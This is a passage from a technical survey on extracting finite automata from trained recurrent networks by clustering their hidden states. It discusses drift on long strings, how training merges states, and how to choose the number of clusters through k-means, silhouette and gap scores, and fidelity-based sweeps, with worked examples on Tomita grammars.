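The counts for regular languages come from short strings, and clusters that are well separated on short strings can disappear on longer ones. Zeng and colleagues saw this in 1993. In all their experiments, the hidden states began as a shapeless cloud and separated into clusters during training. In the grammar 4 network, whose training strings had at most 15 symbols, the clusters were clearly separated after 52 passes.

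Zeng and colleagues then gave the same network strings of up to 50 symbols. Its hidden states stayed in the original clusters at first, but on longer strings they moved away along curved paths until the clusters ran together. The same thing happened in 14 of the 15 networks they had trained successfully. (They left out the vending machine, because every long sequence of coins is acceptable there and the network has nothing to remember.)

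Small errors can cause this if they grow at each step. Suppose two hidden states should be identical but differ by 0.01, and each symbol multiplies the difference by 1.1. After 15 symbols the difference is 0.04, which is too small to matter. After 50 it would be 1.17, more than the whole range of a hidden unit. Training on strings of up to 15 symbols may leave this error uncorrected, because it only matters on longer strings.

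Rounding the hidden values at each step would remove small errors, but it doesn't work on a network that is already trained. When Zeng and colleagues tried it, accuracy on the training strings fell from 100% to 85%, because the clusters weren't at the values they rounded to. Rounding worked when they did it during training as well. Training then took about 30% more passes on average, and they report that the resulting networks are stable on strings of any length.

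Drift explains why the machines that Zeng and colleagues extracted matched the grammars better than the networks did. The machines came from the clean clusters that hidden states formed on short strings, and a finite automaton can't drift. A graph meant to describe a network on 50-symbol strings should come from hidden states collected on strings of that length.

Drift isn't inevitable, however. Muškardin and colleagues found that ambiguity didn't increase in networks that stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols.

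### Why noise requires separate regions

Whether errors grow depends on how strongly the network's update function f can stretch distances. If there is a number L such that

$$\lVert f(h,a) - f(h',a) \rVert \le L\,\lVert h - h' \rVert$$

for all hidden states h and h′ and every symbol a, then no step can multiply a difference by more than L. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, a master's thesis, suggests that trained networks cluster well because they have a small L, which keeps neighboring hidden states close after the next symbol. Marzouk presents this as a conjecture.

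A small L can't be the whole explanation, though. If L is less than 1, differences shrink at every step, which removes errors but also the differences the network needs to keep. Marzouk notes that all prefixes then become equivalent after enough further symbols, which leaves an automaton with a single state. Such a network couldn't learn grammar 5, where changing the first symbol of an even-length string changes the answer however long the string is. To learn that grammar, a network has to pull together hidden states that belong to the same automaton state while keeping different states apart.

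Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that any network that performs a finite-state computation robustly must organize its hidden states in this way. Robustly means that the network still gives the right answers when a small amount of noise disturbs its hidden state. The conclusion, as restated in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN is short for discrete-time recurrent neural network), is that each state of the automaton has its own region of the space of hidden states, and that these regions have three properties:

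1. They are disjoint, so no point is in two of them.
2. They are closed, so each region includes its own boundary.
3. They have non-empty interiors, so each region contains at least a small ball.

A state's region can include every point from which the network gives the same answers as the automaton does from that state, even points that no string reaches.

An informal argument explains two of these properties. Suppose that noise can move the hidden state by any distance up to ε after each symbol, and that the network must still answer correctly. For any two states of the smallest automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. If one point belonged to both states, the network could give only one answer for that continuation from that point, so it would be wrong for one of the states. The regions must therefore be disjoint. They must also contain a ball of radius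 ε around each hidden state that the network reaches, because noise could move the hidden state anywhere in that ball.

The argument also implies that a noisy network whose hidden values all lie between 0 and 1 can keep only finitely many states apart, because only finitely many non-overlapping balls of radius ε fit in that space. Maass and Orponen proved more generally, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, that arbitrarily small noise reduces the power of a broad class of analog machines to that of finite automata.

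Casey's theorem helps explain why k-means does better with a large k. A finite number of disjoint closed regions in a bounded space must be at least some positive distance d apart. Any cluster narrower than d therefore lies within a single region and can't mix two states. Clusters tend to shrink as k grows, though k-means doesn't guarantee that every cluster becomes narrow.

The theorem is still much weaker than the clustering hypothesis. A region can consist of several pieces that are far apart, and the hidden states inside it don't have to form a tight group. The distance d may also be tiny. The theorem applies only to robust networks, and the networks that drifted on long strings were not robust. It also doesn't establish whether training will produce a robust network.

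### How training merges states

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) tracked a network's hidden states as it learned, to find out how training can produce a finite set of states. The network had 100 hidden units and had to report whether the number of 1s in a string was odd, a task for which two states are enough. The training set contained every string of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 strings.

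Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after each pass through the training set. They counted two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was below a small threshold, rather than using k-means. The network began with small random weights, and its automaton at first had only a few states. The automaton then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every string, as the network in effect memorized the answers. The states began to merge around the time the training error reached zero, and kept merging until every arrow led to an existing state. The error then fell suddenly for strings of all lengths, and the network was correct even on strings of 10,000 symbols.

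They explain the merging by continuity. The prefixes 1 and 010 both contain an odd number of 1s, so any continuation has the same right answer after either one. Suppose the network is right after 1 and wrong after 010. The output changes smoothly with the hidden state, so moving the second hidden state toward the first also moves its output toward the right answer. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, can therefore bring the two hidden states together even though the training objective has no term that rewards this.

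Van Rossem and Saxe turned this into a mathematical model of two nearby hidden states. Let d be the difference between them at the start, and let N be the number of continuations in the training data. Let $e_i$ be the initial difference between the network's two outputs after the i-th continuation. If the right answers agree for all N continuations, the squared distance between the hidden states ends at A when A is positive and at 0 otherwise, where

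$$A = \lVert d \rVert^2 - \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\cdot\frac{\langle \lVert e_i \rVert^2 \rangle}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets mean the average over all continuations. The constants $\tau_h$ and $\tau_y$ measure how slowly training changes the hidden states and the outputs computed from them. Training can remove a difference in output by bringing the hidden states together or by making the output less sensitive to the distance between them. If the hidden states adjust quickly and there are many continuations, A is negative and the two hidden states merge completely.

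In this model, training merges two prefixes only if their right answers agree on every continuation in the training data. Otherwise, their final distance is always greater than zero. This is the Myhill–Nerode test for equivalent prefixes, restricted to continuations in the training set. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition.

Not every equivalent pair merged, however. Let G, a number below 1, be the factor by which each step initially shrinks the distance between hidden states. The condition for merging is then roughly

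$$N\,G^{\,r-m} > C$$

where m is the length of the shorter prefix, r is the length of the shortest continuation and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. With G = 0.5 and r = 0, the factor $G^{r-m}$ is 8 for prefixes of three symbols and 1,024 for prefixes of ten. Short prefixes may therefore never merge, even when long ones do. The trained network had many more than two states, and minimisation reduced them to the correct two. Spare copies of this kind would also make k-means fail at k = n.

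The model assumes that training can adjust the two hidden states and the outputs freely, although they share the same weights, and it leaves out noise and interactions with the other hidden states. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behavior with tanh units and with randomly generated automata, so the effect doesn't depend on this particular task. However, with too little data or too large initial weights, networks still learned the training set perfectly but kept the tree of separate states, and they did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. The model may help to explain the drift that Zeng and colleagues saw, since they trained on only 100 to 300 strings, though their networks were of a different type.

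## Why must the number of states be set in advance, and what if it is wrong?

The network that van Rossem and Saxe trained kept many more than two groups of hidden states for a task that needs only two states. So the number of groups in a network can differ from the number of states in the smallest automaton, and an analyst who has only the network knows neither. K-means can't supply either number, because it needs a value of k before it starts. It minimises the sum of squared distances from hidden states to their cluster centres, and a larger k always allows a lower sum.

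### Why the cost can't choose k

Let $J^*(k)$ be the lowest value of J, the total squared distance to the centroids, that any division into k clusters can reach. Then

$$J^*(k+1) \le J^*(k)$$

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, gives a short proof that an extra cluster can always lower J unless J is already zero. If some vector in the best division into k clusters doesn't lie exactly on its centroid, that vector can be made an extra centroid. Its own distance falls to zero and every other vector can keep its old centroid, so J goes down. J reaches zero at the latest when every distinct vector has its own cluster.

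The six values from the earlier k-means example (0.10, 0.12, 0.50, 0.52, 0.90 and 0.92) show the pattern:

| k | Best division | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six values together | 0.6406 |
| 2 | one outer pair, and the other four values | 0.1606 |
| 3 | three pairs | 0.0006 |
| 4 | two pairs and two single values | 0.0004 |
| 5 | one pair and four single values | 0.0002 |
| 6 | six single values | 0 |

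Choosing the k with the lowest J would produce six clusters for six values and about 800 for the 800 or so vectors in Zeng and colleagues' grammar 4 run.

The big drop in J between k = 2 and k = 3 suggests three groups, and some rules for choosing k use such a drop. But J also falls quickly when there are no groups. If the values are spread evenly along an interval, the best k clusters are k equal slices, and J is $1/k^2$ of its value with one cluster. Ten clusters would therefore reduce J by 99%.

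Even a method that always counted the groups correctly could get the number of states wrong, because the hand-built network for grammar 4 described earlier has eight groups for four states.

### Why the true number can be a bad choice

As the previous section reported, setting k to the known number of states, n, gave a perfect clustering for only 49 of 1,350 networks. One reason is extra copies of states. The other is that k-means tends to produce clusters of a particular shape.

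*The next‐generation K‐means algorithm* shows that minimising J is equivalent to fitting a statistical model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. In this model, every group is a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread. As a result, one broad group looks like several, and two tight groups close together look like one.

For example, a network might have one hidden unit and three states. State P has 400 vectors spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. State Q has 100 vectors at 0.80, and state R has 100 at 0.90.

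| k | Best division | J | Are Q and R separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P; Q with R | 5.83 | no |
| 3 | P in two pieces; Q with R | 1.83 | no |
| 4 | P in three pieces; Q with R | 1.09 | no |
| 5 | P in three pieces; Q; R | 0.59 | yes |

At k = 3, splitting P in half lowers J by 4.0, while separating Q from R lowers it by only 0.5. K-means therefore splits P, which is one state, and merges Q and R, which are two, even though the gaps between the states are easy to see. If the network accepts at Q and rejects at R, the graph gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them. So k-means fails at the true number of states, and it also fails at k = 4. Better starting centroids wouldn't help at k = 3, because the correct division has a worse J (5.33) than the one k-means chooses (1.83).

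Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016), in *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails*, found that k-means can fail even when given the correct k, using artificial data with three well-separated round groups. When the groups had different radii, k-means cut the data into three regions of about equal volume instead of finding the groups. It also failed when the radii were equal but the groups held 69%, 29% and 2% of the points. In another test, it put a handful of outliers in their own cluster and merged two of the real groups. Clustering hidden states could easily run into the same problems, since the strings visit some states far more often than others.

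Groups that touch are usually the last to separate as the number of clusters, k, increases. Schubert generated data with 25 groups, some of them overlapping. At k = 21, the well-separated groups each had their own cluster, but touching groups still shared clusters. Going from 24 to 25 clusters changed only three overlapping groups in the middle, which had been sharing two clusters. In a state graph, a late split like this could separate an accepting state from a rejecting one.

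Muškardin and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew roughly how many groups to expect. They built Elman networks by hand from the known DFAs, added random noise to the weights and retrained them, and 95 of the retrained networks reached 100% accuracy. With k = n, the correct number of states for the language, k-means clustered 3 of those 95 perfectly. With k = 6n, it clustered 90 perfectly. Setting k = n was too low even before retraining, because the hand-built networks had one group for each combination of state and symbol.

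### Too few clusters: grammar 4 with k = 3

When the number of clusters, k, is smaller than the number of states in the smallest DFA, the graph can't be correct, because at least one cluster has to represent two different states. Some continuation is accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other.

Grammar 4, "no 000 anywhere", needs four states. Suppose a network has learned it perfectly, and the analyst sets k = 3. One plausible result is that the prefixes ending in a single 0 share a cluster with the prefixes ending in 00:

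| Cluster | Prefixes it contains | Output | Moves on 0 | Moves on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | no 000, and no 0 at the end | accept | all to 2 | all to 1 |
| 2 | no 000, and one or two 0s at the end | accept | about two thirds to 2, one third to 3 | all to 1 |
| 3 | 000 has occurred | reject | all to 3 | all to 3 |

The fractions for cluster 2 come from random strings of 0s and 1s. As such a string is read, before 000 first occurs, it ends in exactly one 0 four times on average, and in exactly two 0s twice. Another 0 follows half the time, so there are two moves from "one 0" to "two 0s", which stay inside cluster 2, for every move from "two 0s" to cluster 3.

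Under the majority rule, the arrow from cluster 2 on 0 therefore leads back to cluster 2. No arrow from clusters 1 or 2 leads to cluster 3, the only rejecting state, so the graph can never reach it and accepts every string. Minimisation then removes cluster 3 and merges the other two, leaving a single accepting state with two loops.

This graph is right whenever the correct answer is "accept", so its accuracy depends on how many strings of a given length avoid 000:

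| String length | Strings classified correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| 5 | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| 10 | 504 of 1,024 | 49% |
| 15 | 10,609 of 32,768 | 32% |
| 20 | 223,317 of 1,048,576 | 21% |

The graph contains none of the rule, but it would look passable in a test on short strings. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, it would score 50% at every length.

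Collecting more strings doesn't help. A string has to end in two 0s before it can end in three, so every move from cluster 2 to cluster 3 comes after a move on 0 that stayed inside cluster 2. So the moves that stay are at least as common as the moves that leave, whichever strings the analyst picks.

Overriding the majority rule doesn't fix the graph either, because cluster 2 needs two different arrows on 0 and a DFA allows only one. If the analyst redirects the arrow on 0 to cluster 3, the graph rejects every string that contains 00. It then classifies 21 of the 32 strings of length 5 correctly, and 23,756 of the 32,768 strings of length 15. This is worse than the majority rule on the short strings and better on the long ones, but the graph still accepts the wrong language.

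The counts show a sign of the error, because a third of the moves from cluster 2 on input 0 don't go where the arrow points. But the finished graph has one state and no missing arrows, so it looks better than a correct graph.

### Too many clusters

Extra clusters are often harmless because minimisation can merge them, as it did when it reduced the six-cluster example to four states. Marzouk describes choosing a fairly large k and then minimising as the general rule in this work. However, minimisation depends on correct arrows between clusters, and a larger k makes those arrows harder to infer from transition counts.

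Each cluster needs one arrow per symbol, so the number of arrows grows with k while the number of recorded moves stays the same. Zeng and colleagues' grammar 4 sample contains about 800 moves. With k = 4 there are 8 arrows, with an average of 100 moves each. With k = 20 the average is 20 moves, and with k = 200 it is 2. Because some clusters get many more visits than others, many arrows would be based on a single move or none.

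A majority vote is less reliable when it has fewer moves to count. Suppose 20% of the moves from a cluster on some symbol go to one wrong cluster and the rest go to the right one. A vote over 21 moves picks the wrong destination about once in 1,000 times. With 3 moves the risk is about 10%, and with a single move it is 20%. Raising k makes clusters smaller, so fewer moves decide each arrow. But smaller clusters also usually mix fewer states, which should reduce the share of stray moves.

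A single wrong arrow can stop minimisation from merging a surplus cluster. In the six-cluster example, clusters 1 and 2 were both copies of state A, and on a 0 both led to cluster 3. If cluster 2 were so rare that its arrow on 0 was based on one stray move to cluster 1, that arrow would be wrong and the other eleven would still be right. But clusters 1 and 2 would no longer behave alike, because the continuation 000 would be rejected starting from cluster 1 and accepted starting from cluster 2. Minimisation would therefore keep them separate and return five states instead of four.

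The five-state machine fails to count a 0 that comes right after 01 if the machine is in cluster 2 at that point. On strings of length 5 it makes one mistake, accepting 01000. On strings of length 15 it makes 2,650 mistakes, or 8%, because longer strings are more likely to follow the incorrect arrow. An analyst who didn't know the grammar couldn't tell from the number of states that anything was wrong, because a network may actually need five states.

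This problem affects the centroid rule less, because the rule doesn't depend on the number of recorded moves. Narrow clusters also have centroids closer to hidden states that the network produces. This may partly explain why Zeng and colleagues, who used the centroid rule, got more reliable results with a large k.

In the extreme case, every distinct vector gets its own cluster. If the analyst builds the graph by counting moves between clusters, it is usually a tree with one node for each prefix in the sample. The tree reproduces the network's answer on every stored prefix, but it has no arrow for a string that continues past the end of a branch, so it does not generalise beyond the sample.

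Minimisation won't reliably turn this tree into the right automaton. If the analyst sends all the missing arrows to an extra rejecting state, two equivalent prefixes look different whenever the sample contains an accepted continuation of one but not of the other. The tree resembles the one van Rossem and Saxe extracted early in training, but theirs reflected what the network was doing at the time, while this one results from the choice of k.

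### What happened when k ran from 3 to 15

Wang and colleagues measured how much k matters. They trained ten second-order networks on each of the seven Tomita grammars, each with a different random starting vector. After enough training, all the networks classified every test string correctly. For each network they built a graph with every k from 3 to 15, which gave 130 graphs per grammar. They counted a graph as a success only if it also classified every test string correctly. Since the networks made no mistakes on these strings, the failures came from the extraction.

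The success rate was 100% for grammar 1 and 50% for grammar 3, with an average of 75% over the seven grammars. When k was below 8, the graphs for every grammar except 1 and 2 had poor average accuracy, and the results varied a lot between networks. With larger k, accuracy rose and varied less between networks. The exceptions make sense because the smallest automata for grammars 1 and 2 have only two and three states, respectively.

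The failures at small k were partly due to the three-symbol minimum for training strings, which, as described earlier, gave some of the extracted machines extra states:

| Grammar | States in the textbook DFA | States in the extracted DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 |

So the textbook count was the wrong number for these networks, even as a lower limit. An analyst who set k = 5 for grammar 7 couldn't have obtained the seven-state machine however well k-means worked. (The textbook machines would still have passed the test, because the test strings also had at least three symbols. But at k = 3, even these were out of reach for all three grammars.)

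Wang and colleagues blame many of the failures on starting the range at k = 3, but this can't be the whole explanation for grammar 3. Its 50% success rate means that 65 graphs failed. Only 30 of the 130 graphs had fewer than six clusters, so at least 35 of the 100 with six or more must have failed. Even if every graph with k below 8 failed, at least 15 of the 80 with k = 8 or more must have failed as well.

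Network size also affected which values of k worked. On grammar 3, a network with five hidden units gave no correct graph at any k that Wang and colleagues tried. Networks with more than ten units gave correct graphs over a wider range of k, although those with more than 25 units needed a k above 8. Wang and colleagues take a wide range of successful values as a sign that the network's states are well separated. On this view, a graph that is correct at only one or two values of k is a reason to doubt the network's states as well as the clustering.

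They also measured how well separated the clusters were, using the silhouette coefficient. It was low and erratic below about k = 6 and almost flat above that. They argue that once each real group has a cluster, the surplus clusters pick up only a few outliers, which hardly affect the score, and minimisation later removes these clusters. This is harmless when the outlier clusters' arrows are good enough for minimisation to merge them correctly. In the less harmless example with P, Q and R, k-means splits a broad state into extra clusters while two other states still share one.

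Merrill and Tsilivis used k = 20 and found by inspection that their results didn't depend much on k, which they thought reasonable because no Tomita grammar needs more than seven states. But twenty clusters are not always enough, even for these languages. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang and colleagues trained several types of network on data with four wrong labels and extracted graphs with k = 20. For most types, the graph and the network almost always agreed, but the multiplicative-integration RNN was the exception. On grammar 7, it was about 99% accurate, but its graph agreed with it on only 40% of the test strings. This was a single run, and agreement improved as k rose from 6 to 30. The other networks had learned the same language from equally noisy data, so the number of clusters needed depends on the network as well as the language.

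## How do researchers choose the number of clusters?

No formula gives the right number of clusters, k, for a trained network. Many researchers deliberately set k high and then minimise the graph to remove the excess states. Others pick the k with the best clustering score, or build several graphs and compare how they behave. A few keep k small so that people can read the graph.

### Setting k high and minimising

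Marzouk describes over-clustering, the general rule of setting k well above the expected number of states. This takes little effort because the analyst builds only one graph and needs only a rough upper estimate of the number of states.

The rule doesn't specify how high k should be. Marzouk's experiments on the Tomita grammars used k = 5, 10 and 15, and k = 5 leaves no surplus for grammar 7, whose smallest DFA has five states. Merrill and Tsilivis set k = 20 for the same languages, about three times the seven states they allowed for. Muškardin and colleagues needed eight times the true number of states to cluster 58% of their networks perfectly. All of these researchers knew the language in advance, but for a network trained on real data, where the language may be unknown, 20 clusters could be far too many or far too few.

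Minimisation can merge the extra clusters created by a large k if no cluster mixes different states and every arrow leads to a cluster of the correct next state. If a state has five clusters, for example, arrows to that state can lead to any of the five. The graph still gives the right answers, and minimisation merges the five clusters into one. But minimisation can't separate two states that share a cluster or correct an arrow that leads to the wrong state.

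Merrill and Tsilivis's result for grammar 7 (some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s) is a bad failure of this kind. The smallest machine they got from 20 clusters had one state, while the correct machine has four (neither count includes the state for strings that can no longer be accepted). In a one-state machine, each symbol either changes nothing or rejects the string for good, so the machine can't keep track of which block of 0s or 1s it is in. The 57% accuracy for this grammar is an average over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, so repeating the extraction as a check would have given nearly the same wrong result every time.

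### Scores based on distance

Researchers can use several general-purpose scores to compare clusterings with different k. These scores depend only on the stored vectors, so using them requires no knowledge of the language.

The elbow method plots J, the total squared distance to the centroids, against k. The analyst looks for the point where the curve flattens, assuming that more clusters would only split real groups. For the six values used earlier (0.10, 0.12, 0.50, 0.52, 0.90 and 0.92), the elbow is at k = 3. But J also falls steeply and then flattens for evenly spread values, so an analyst could easily see an elbow in data without groups.

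The silhouette coefficient, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how much closer a vector is to its own cluster than to the next one. For a vector i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its cluster. Let b(i) be its average distance to the members of another cluster, taking whichever cluster makes this smallest. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

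Each vector's silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and a vector alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The silhouette score of a clustering is the average over all vectors, and the analyst picks the number of clusters, k, with the highest average.

With k = 3, the value 0.10 in the example shares a cluster with 0.12, so a = 0.02. The nearest other cluster contains 0.50 and 0.52, so b = 0.41 and s = 0.39/0.41, or about 0.95. The average s over all six values is also 0.95. It is 0.65 at k = 2 and 0.63 at k = 4, so choosing the k with the highest average correctly gives three groups.

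Real vectors often give no such clear peak. *Recurrent Temporal Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Unsupervised Encoders for Biomechanical Movement Sequences* (2026) reports a sweep from k = 2 to k = 20 for a recurrent model of movement data. J fell smoothly from 33,148 to 17,546 with no sharp elbow. The silhouette fell from 0.247 to 0.142 and was roughly flat from k = 7. The paper attributes this decline to weakly separated clusters, for which the silhouette tends to be higher when there are a few large clusters. The study used k = 10 for its comparisons, though neither curve gives a reason to prefer that value. For the networks that Wang and colleagues trained, the silhouette was almost flat above about k = 6, so it was useful for ruling out small values but not for choosing among larger ones.

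The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001, tries to correct for the fact that J falls even when there are no groups. The analyst generates B artificial data sets with values spread evenly over the range of the real data, runs k-means on each and compares:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log J_b(k) \;-\; \log J(k)$$

Here $J_b(k)$ is the value of J for the b-th artificial data set. A large gap means k clusters fit the real data much better than they fit data without groups. The usual rule picks the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap at k + 1 minus an allowance for random variation.

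All three scores can fail on the three-state example from the previous section, in which state P is a broad group and states Q and R are tight groups close together. As before, suppose the network accepts at Q and rejects at R, so the graph needs a separate node for each.

| k | J | Silhouette | Gap | Are Q and R separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.17 | undefined | −0.43 | no |
| 2 | 5.83 | 0.83 | 0.55 | no |
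| 3 | 1.83 | 0.72 | 0.90 | no |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.84 | no |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.01 | yes |

(The gaps use natural logarithms and perfectly even reference data.)

The elbow and the highest silhouette are both at k = 2. The gap statistic gives k = 3, the true number of states, but k-means then splits P in half and puts Q and R in one cluster. The correct division into P, Q and R would have a silhouette of 0.84, higher than any in the table. K-means can reach it from some starting centroids, but the division that splits P has a lower J, so an analyst who keeps only the run with the lowest J discards the correct division before comparing silhouettes.

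These scores improve with more empty space between clusters and don't depend on the network's outputs or transitions. Every number in the table would be the same if the network accepted at both Q and R, even though merging them might then be correct.

### Choosing by how the graph behaves

An analyst can also test the finished graphs on strings and keep one that performs well. Omlin and Giles did this with the grid method, where the analyst sets q, the number of bins per hidden unit, instead of k. They extract and minimise an automaton at q = 2, then at q = 3, and so on, and stop at the first consistent automaton, meaning one that classifies every training string correctly.

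They tested the rule on a random language whose smallest DFA has ten states. They made five training sets of different sizes and trained 25 second-order networks with eight hidden units on each. From every network they extracted automata with q from 2 to 10, discarded the inconsistent ones, and measured how often the rest misclassified new strings. The average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols were:

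| Training strings | Networks | First consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Omlin and Giles choose the first automaton that is consistent with the training set, which was also the smallest in every experiment. They appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that large automata tend to overfit the training set. Their rule needs no separate labelled data, so every labelled string can be used for training.

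The rule works less well when the training set is too small to expose a wrong automaton. With 50 training strings, the chosen automata classified all 50 correctly but failed on about 42% of long strings. Larger automata did slightly better, though the difference was within statistical error. The same rule could be used with k-means by raising k instead of q, but the first consistent graph might not be the smallest, so it would be worth comparing minimised sizes as well.

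Real data contain exceptions and mistakes, so a small automaton may not get every training string right. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) instead chose k by how well the extracted transducer scored on held-out data. A transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads, and they used theirs for tasks such as inflecting words. Their search allowed any k from 50 up to the number of distinct hidden-state vectors in the data set, which would give each distinct vector its own cluster.

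Ginn and colleagues tried 100 combinations of k and two other settings for most data sets, and 25 for data sets with more than 5,000 examples. They kept the combination with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The other two settings control a later step that splits clusters whose members behave differently, so k doesn't fix the final number of states. Ginn and colleagues don't list the selected values of k, but they show the transducer for Cebuano, which has 280 states after splitting and minimisation, compared with 30 in one that human experts wrote.

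With few held-out examples, a transducer can score well by luck. Ginn and colleagues had only 8 held-out examples for Tajik and 9 for Zarma. A transducer that is right 80% of the time has a 17% chance of getting 8 out of 8. Among 100 such transducers with independent errors, about 17 would get a perfect score, and a search based on that score couldn't distinguish them from a transducer that is always right.

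### Accuracy is the wrong target for understanding a network

Omlin and Giles wanted to recover the grammar, and Ginn and colleagues wanted accurate transducers. For both purposes, it makes sense to prefer the graph that gives the most correct answers. But someone who wants to understand the network needs a faithful graph, meaning one that gives the same answer as the network even when the network is wrong.

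The two criteria can favour different graphs. In Omlin and Giles's experiment with 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.59% of the long strings, while the automata that the rule selected misclassified only 0.02%. The automata therefore disagreed with the networks on at least 4.57% of the strings on average.

Wang and colleagues' results for grammar 4, "no 000 anywhere", contain a much more extreme case. They tested networks and extracted automata on strings of 200 symbols at several stages of training:

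| Passes through the training data | Network accuracy | Automaton accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.14% | at least 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.41% | 100% | 0.41% |

(The source labels these figures as errors, but it gives perfect scores as 1.0, so they must be accuracies. The fidelity column follows from the other two, because there are only two possible answers.)

After 10 passes, the network and the automaton were both wrong on nearly every long string, so they almost always agreed. After 50 passes, the automaton made no mistakes, but the network was still wrong on nearly every long string. The second automaton is far more accurate than the first, but it is almost completely wrong as a description of what the network does with long strings. The network after 50 passes made no mistakes on the ordinary test strings, which had at most 15 symbols, so an analyst who used only those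 strings would have seen no sign of this mismatch.

To select for fidelity, the analyst compares each graph's outputs with the network's outputs instead of the correct labels. This also avoids relying on tiny held-out sets, because the network can label as many new strings as the analyst generates.

### Choosing and testing on different strings

The strings used to choose k can't also be used for the final score, because picking the best of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. Suppose an analyst builds 13 graphs, one for each k from 3 to 15, and each agrees with the network on 90% of all strings. If the analyst tests each graph on its own random sample of 100 strings, the best score will be about 95% on average. On new strings, the winning graph would score about 90%. The effect is smaller if the analyst tests all the graphs on the same 100 strings, since their scores then tend to rise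 and fall together, but it doesn't usually disappear.

Ginn and colleagues avoided this by keeping their test data out of the search. Wang and colleagues, however, collected hidden states while testing the networks and then judged the graphs by their accuracy on the test set, so they probably used the same strings to build the graphs and to evaluate them. For grammars 3, 4 and 5, at least, this overlap doesn't explain their success, because the graphs from their fully trained networks also correctly classified 100,000 separate strings of 200 symbols.

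### Keeping k small enough to read

Some analysts choose k to make the graph easy to read. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) presents the number of clusters as a way to control the level of abstraction, and one of its examples has only two clusters. A small k helps because a complete graph has one arrow for every combination of cluster and symbol. With 20 clusters, that means 40 arrows for two symbols and 20,000 for a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

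The drawback of a small k is that it forces different states into the same cluster. An analyst can make this visible by labelling each arrow with the fraction of moves that follow it, instead of keeping only the most common move. In the earlier three-cluster graph for grammar 4, the labels would at least show that a third of the moves on 0 from the mixed cluster lead to rejection, which was not visible under the majority rule.

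The network always accepts 00 and always rejects 000, but that graph would still reject 00 a third of the time and 000 only five times in nine. The shares describe the mixture of hidden states in the cluster, and a reader could easily mistake them for randomness in the network.

Choosing k for fidelity and then minimising the graph is safer, because minimisation makes the graph smaller without changing its outputs. If the result is still too large to read, the analyst can lower k and report how much fidelity drops.

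### Sweeping k and reporting the whole curve

Every rule for picking a single k can fail, so it makes more sense to try many values and report the results for each. Each step of the following procedure addresses a failure described above, but no one has tested the whole procedure against the alternatives.

1. Generate three separate sets of strings, for building the graphs, choosing k and the final test, and record the network's answers for all of them. Include strings as long as those the graph is supposed to cover.
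2. Build and minimise a graph for each k from 2 upward, going well beyond the expected number of states. Collect more strings as k grows, so that each arrow still has enough recorded moves behind it.
3. Repeat each extraction with several random starts for k-means, and train several networks from different starting weights. K-means can settle on a bad division, and two networks can learn the same language with different hidden states.
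4. Plot fidelity and the minimised number of states against k, showing every run as well as the average.
5. If a particular graph is needed, take one from the smallest k in a range where both curves are flat and fidelity is high, and measure its fidelity on the final set of strings.

The two curves together say more than either does alone:

| As k rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fidelity levels off near 100% and the minimised size stops changing | the extra clusters are copies, and minimisation is merging them correctly |
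| Fidelity and minimised size both keep rising | k is still too small, or the network doesn't have a small set of states |
| Minimised size keeps rising but fidelity is flat or falls | too few recorded moves decide each arrow |
| Both curves are flat but fidelity is low | a larger k won't help soon, and the strings, the arrows or the network need checking |

Giles and colleagues' random-grammar experiment fits the first row, since the same ten-state automaton recurred at several values of q. Merrill and Tsilivis's result for grammar 7 may belong in the last row, since their results varied little with k and their five runs agreed closely on a wrong machine.

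Publishing the whole curve lets readers check whether the chosen k lies in a wide stable range or is one lucky value among failures.

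## Which methods avoid fixing the number, and what do they fix instead?

A sweep over k produces many partitions of the hidden states, but each partition is fixed once k-means finishes, so two hidden states that share a cluster are never separated later in the extraction. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, call this an inherent weakness of both the grid method and k-means. Several methods try to avoid it, some by starting with one big cell and splitting it when it causes a contradiction, and others by starting with a separate node for every prefix and merging nodes. None of them needs k, but the analyst still has to set some other parameter, such as a distance, a threshold or a time limit, and the number of states in the graph can depend heavily on it.

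### Setting a distance

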